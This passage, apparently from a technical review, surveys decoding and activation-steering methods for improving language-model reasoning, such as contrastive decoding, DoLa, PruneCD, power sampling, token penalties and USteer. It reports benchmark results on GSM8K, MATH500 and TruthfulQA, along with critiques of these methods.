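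With a 1.5-billion-parameter weak model, LLaMA 65B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 51.0% to 57.7% at β = 0.25, but fell to 44.6% at β = 1. The choice of weak model also matters. When *DoLa* used a 7B weak model, LLaMA 65B's accuracy fell from 51.2% to 44.0%. *DoLa* suggests that the 7B model can reason to some extent, so subtracting its scores also removes some of the strong model's reasoning.

O'Brien and Lewis found no gain on the harder MATH problems, and no consistent gain on GSM8K without a written chain of thought. In 100 GSM8K solutions, arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8, while missing steps fell from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21. The sample is small, but a separate test of arithmetic alone also showed a slight decline. Excessive repetition fell from 4 cases to 3, so there was no sign that the better reasoning made the text less fluent.

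With sampling, the first step, discarding unlikely tokens, could produce a gain by itself. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) found that, in models that describe images, the improvement on free-form text came from discarding tokens and not from the subtraction. Discarding tokens can't explain the GSM8K gains above, because O'Brien and Lewis used greedy decoding, which such filters don't affect.

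### Contrasting layers of one model

DoLa needs no second model. It applies the model's output step to an early layer as well as the last one, and scores each sufficiently likely token by

ln(p_last(v)/p_early(v))

For the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" is probable at every layer, while "Olympia" becomes more probable only in the later ones. Contrasting the last layer with an early one therefore favours "Olympia". At each token, the method uses the early layer whose distribution differs most from the last layer's.

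On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of LLaMA 33B's answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%. On GSM8K, the three larger models gained only 1 to 3 points, and the 7B model lost 0.3 points. GPT-4, instructed to ignore facts, rated the grammar and cohesion of answers higher with DoLa for three of the four models and about the same for the largest. DoLa tended to repeat sentences in long chains of reasoning, so the researchers added a repetition penalty.

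In a control experiment on FACTOR News, where a model picks the true continuation from four, contrasting the final layer with a randomly chosen earlier layer lowered LLaMA 13B's accuracy from 61.1% to 53.8%, while using the layer DoLa chose raised it to 62.5%. The 33B and 65B models showed the same pattern. The 7B model improved even with random layers, though less than with DoLa's choice. In the much smaller GPT-2 Medium, DoLa itself cut accuracy from 41.0% to 22.2%, perhaps because a small model's layers differ too little in the knowledge they encode.

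Later results are mixed. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, reran DoLa on six models, four of them the original LLaMA models, and it raised multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA in all six. But Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, found that the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B provide almost no information. The distributions from these layers had an average entropy of 11.75, almost the same as the 11.76 of a uniform distribution over the model's roughly 128,000 tokens. Contrasting with such a layer therefore subtracts nearly the same amount from every token's score, which leaves the ranking almost unchanged.

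Their replacement, PruneCD, gets its weak predictions by running the model without the layers whose removal most reduces truthfulness. The table shows how each of the three kinds of contrast affects reasoning and factual recall.

| Method | Model | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding, β = 0.5 | LLaMA 65B | 51.0% → 56.8% | 72.2% → 69.9% |
| DoLa | Llama 3.1 8B | 77.2% → 78.2% | 67.0% → 67.3% |
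| PruneCD | Llama 3.1 8B | 77.2% → 81.4% | 67.0% → 67.5% |

Reasoning improved more than recall in every row of the table, even though DoLa and PruneCD are designed to improve factual accuracy. GPT-4o also preferred PruneCD's answers overall, choosing them over greedy answers in 111 of 160 comparisons and the greedy answers in 28.

### Sharpening whole solutions

A low temperature sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, instead sharpen the probability of each complete text x:

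p_sharp(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(y)^α, with the sum over all texts y.

Suppose a model starts with approach A 40% of the time, which leads to a single solution, and with approach B 60% of the time, which leads to three solutions, each with an overall probability of 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, the model chooses B more often, 69% of the time. Sharpening whole texts with α = 2 gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so the model chooses A 57% of the time. Sharpening whole texts therefore favours a first step that leads to one likely solution over one that leads to several less likely solutions.

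Nobody can compute the sum over all texts, so Karan and Du approximate the result. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The software then picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version depending largely on how probable it is. After ten attempts, the model writes the next block. On MATH500, this method used almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

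The table gives accuracy on MATH500 and win rates on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares open-ended answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model | MATH500, ordinary | Low temperature | Sharpened | AlpacaEval, ordinary | Low temperature | Sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
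| Phi-3.5 mini | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 14.8% | 18.2% | 17.7% |

Both scores rose in all three models, so reasoning improved without making open-ended answers worse. But lowering the temperature alone produced most of the improvement in mathematics, with almost no extra computation. *Power-SMC* (2026) made the sharpening 7 to 40 times faster and matched or beat the original method in 13 of 16 tests.

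In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) accept that the gains are real but dispute the explanation. They found that these samplers never get close to the sharpened distribution and in effect keep the most probable candidates. A much simpler method generates 16 solutions in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. It scored 70.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5 7B, against 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling.

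Talwar and colleagues tested the sharpened distribution itself by training models to match it closely. This changes the weights, so it isn't a decoding-time intervention. The instruction-tuned Qwen model scored 78.4% on MATH500, 3 points higher than with low-temperature sampling, but Phi-3.5 mini did worse than with Power-SMC. The base Qwen model collapsed into very short replies. Short texts have an advantage because each extra token multiplies a text's probability by at most 1. The cruder samplers avoided this failure because they didn't match the sharpened distribution closely.

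Sharpening can also raise the chance of a correct solution and still produce a worse final answer. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, combined sharpening with majority voting, and scores fell in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. Suppose three solutions that reach the correct answer have a probability of 10% each, one wrong solution has 13.5%, and the rest is spread thinly over many different wrong answers. The correct answer would usually win a vote, by 30% to 13.5%. Sharpening with α = 4 raises the correct answer's share to 47% but the wrong solution's to 53%, so the wrong answer becomes the more likely winner.

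### Discouraging "wait" and "alternatively"

Some reasoning models abandon promising approaches too early. In 2025, Yue Wang and colleagues introduced a penalty on switching between lines of thought. It subtracts a fixed amount from the logits of words such as "alternatively", only for a set number of tokens after a new line of thought begins. Wang and colleagues reported higher accuracy on difficult tests without retraining the models.

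NoWait, which Chenlong Wang and colleagues proposed the same year, goes further and bans words such as "wait" and "hmm" throughout the reasoning. It shortened reasoning traces by 27% to 51% in five model families while largely preserving accuracy, so its main benefit is efficiency. Shorter traces are also less likely to hit a length limit, which can raise scores even if the reasoning is no better.

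Both methods rely only on the fact that these models tend to reconsider too often, and neither checks whether the current approach is any good. When the model's first approach is wrong, the same penalty could keep it from switching to a better one. These results also don't show how fluency changed, because a shorter trace isn't necessarily more fluent.

### Steering towards better reasoning

Researchers can build a steering vector from the difference between a model's successful and failed reasoning. In *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang and Lei (2026) gave a model a strong and a weak prompt for the same problem and kept the cases where only the strong prompt produced the right answer. They then used a classifier to build the vector, as in the honesty experiments. A vector for deduction raised Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K accuracy from 76.3% to 78.3%, and a refined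 version raised it to 79.4%.

Too much steering lowered scores again. The gains also depended on the decoding method. On a test of inferring the best explanation, the basic vector added 7 points under greedy decoding but only 0.1 under sampling. For this test and the deduction test, the researchers excluded unfinished replies, which could hide cases where steering made the model ramble.

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, compute a new direction at every token. Their method, USteer, works as follows in each steered layer:

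1. The software finds the token c that the layer's activations h currently favour, after the model's usual rescaling.
2. It measures how closely h lines up with that token's list of numbers, using the score g = (u(c) · h)²/|h|².
3. It moves the activations a distance α in the direction that raises g fastest.

USteer thus makes the model's most likely outputs even more likely. This helps only if more confident predictions are generally more accurate, and the researchers found that they were, even several layers before the last.

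The next table compares it with DoLa and with ITI and TruthX, which both add a fixed direction for truthfulness. AQuA is a multiple-choice algebra test, and StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts.

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | Llama 3.2 1B, AQuA | Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5 3B, StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 37.8% | 79.9% | 68.6% |
| DoLa | 36.4% | 31.5% | 78.9% | 66.8% |
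| ITI | 35.6% | 37.8% | 80.9% | 68.1% |
| TruthX | 34.9% | 36.2% | 80.1% | 67.3% |
| USteer | 36.2% | 39.4% | 81.0% | 70.7% |

DoLa helped the Llama model on GSM8K but hurt it on AQuA, and it hurt the Qwen model on GSM8K. A signal that separates right tokens from wrong ones in one model or task can therefore reduce accuracy in another. USteer improved every score, but some of the gains are tiny, such as 1.6 points on AQuA, which amounts to four questions. The researchers also tuned its strength for each test, from 0.03 to 0.9, so a setting that works on one test may be far too strong for another. The main results don't include a measure of fluency.

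### Many attempts at different temperatures

Higher temperatures can help when a model makes many attempts and something else picks out the correct ones. Suppose a model solves one problem 1% of the time at a low temperature and never at a high one, and the reverse holds for a second problem. With 200 attempts per problem at the low temperature, it solves 0.87 problems on average. Splitting these attempts evenly between the two temperatures raises the average to 1.27.

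Wu and colleagues tested four small Qwen3 models at temperatures from 0 to 1.2. Combining attempts from all the temperatures raised the share of problems solved at least once by an average of 7.3 percentage points over a single temperature, but it also used about 12,000 attempts per problem instead of 1,024. They ran a fairer test with Qwen3 4B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Raising the number of attempts at one temperature from 1,024 to 13,312 solved no new problems, while mixing temperatures solved two more.

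Average accuracy per attempt was nearly the same at every temperature, so hotter sampling wasn't better in itself. But the best temperature varied by problem, and sampling at different temperatures produced a greater variety of solutions. The extra solutions are useful only with a reliable way to recognise the correct ones, and Wu and colleagues used the known answers for this.

A change that doesn't favour correct tokens over wrong ones can sometimes improve reasoning by disrupting a specific failure. For example, a little randomness can get a reasoning model out of a loop, even without a checker. The rule that such a change can at best do no harm is therefore too strict.
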